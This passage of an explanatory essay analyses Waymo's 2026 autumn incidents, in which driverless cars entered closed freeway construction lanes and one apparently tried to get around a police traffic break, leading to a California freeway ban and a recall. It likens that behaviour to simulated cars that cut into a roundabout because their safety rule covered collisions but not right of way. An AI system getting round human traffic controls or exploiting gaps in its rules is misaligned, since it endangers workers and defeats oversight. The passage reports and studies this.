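The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) describes three cars entering a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Another car appeared to try to get around a traffic break, in which highway patrol officers hold back traffic.

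California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, calling its driverless freeway driving an "imminent hazard". The ban remains until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem. Waymo then paused freeway driving across the US. It had allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The new recall covers 4,488 vehicles, and at the end of November Waymo had no final fix beyond keeping them off freeways.

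Most of the causes in the July filing are not errors in forecasting people. A car that doesn't recognise a lane closure may treat the lane as free space, and an accurate traffic forecast could make the lane look even safer because nobody else is driving into it. Giving other hazards too much priority is a fault in how the software weighs risks, though a bad forecast could have contributed, for example by exaggerating the danger from a vehicle in the next lane. The filing doesn't identify the other hazards.

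The cause of the November incidents is less clear, because California's statement describes what the cars did without explaining why. The incidents happened after the June update, so either the update didn't work in those conditions or the cause was different. The attempt to pass the traffic break resembles the behavior of the simulated cars that cut into a roundabout because their safety rule covered collisions but not right of way. Passing the police might not have caused a collision, but it would have defeated the purpose of holding back the traffic.

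Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 autumn incidents in closed lanes, so the incidents would not appear in a comparison of injury crashes. They may still have been dangerous, because 11 incidents without a collision are compatible with a collision risk of up to 24% per incident, by the same calculation as for the 11 aircraft rescues. The people at risk include construction workers on foot.
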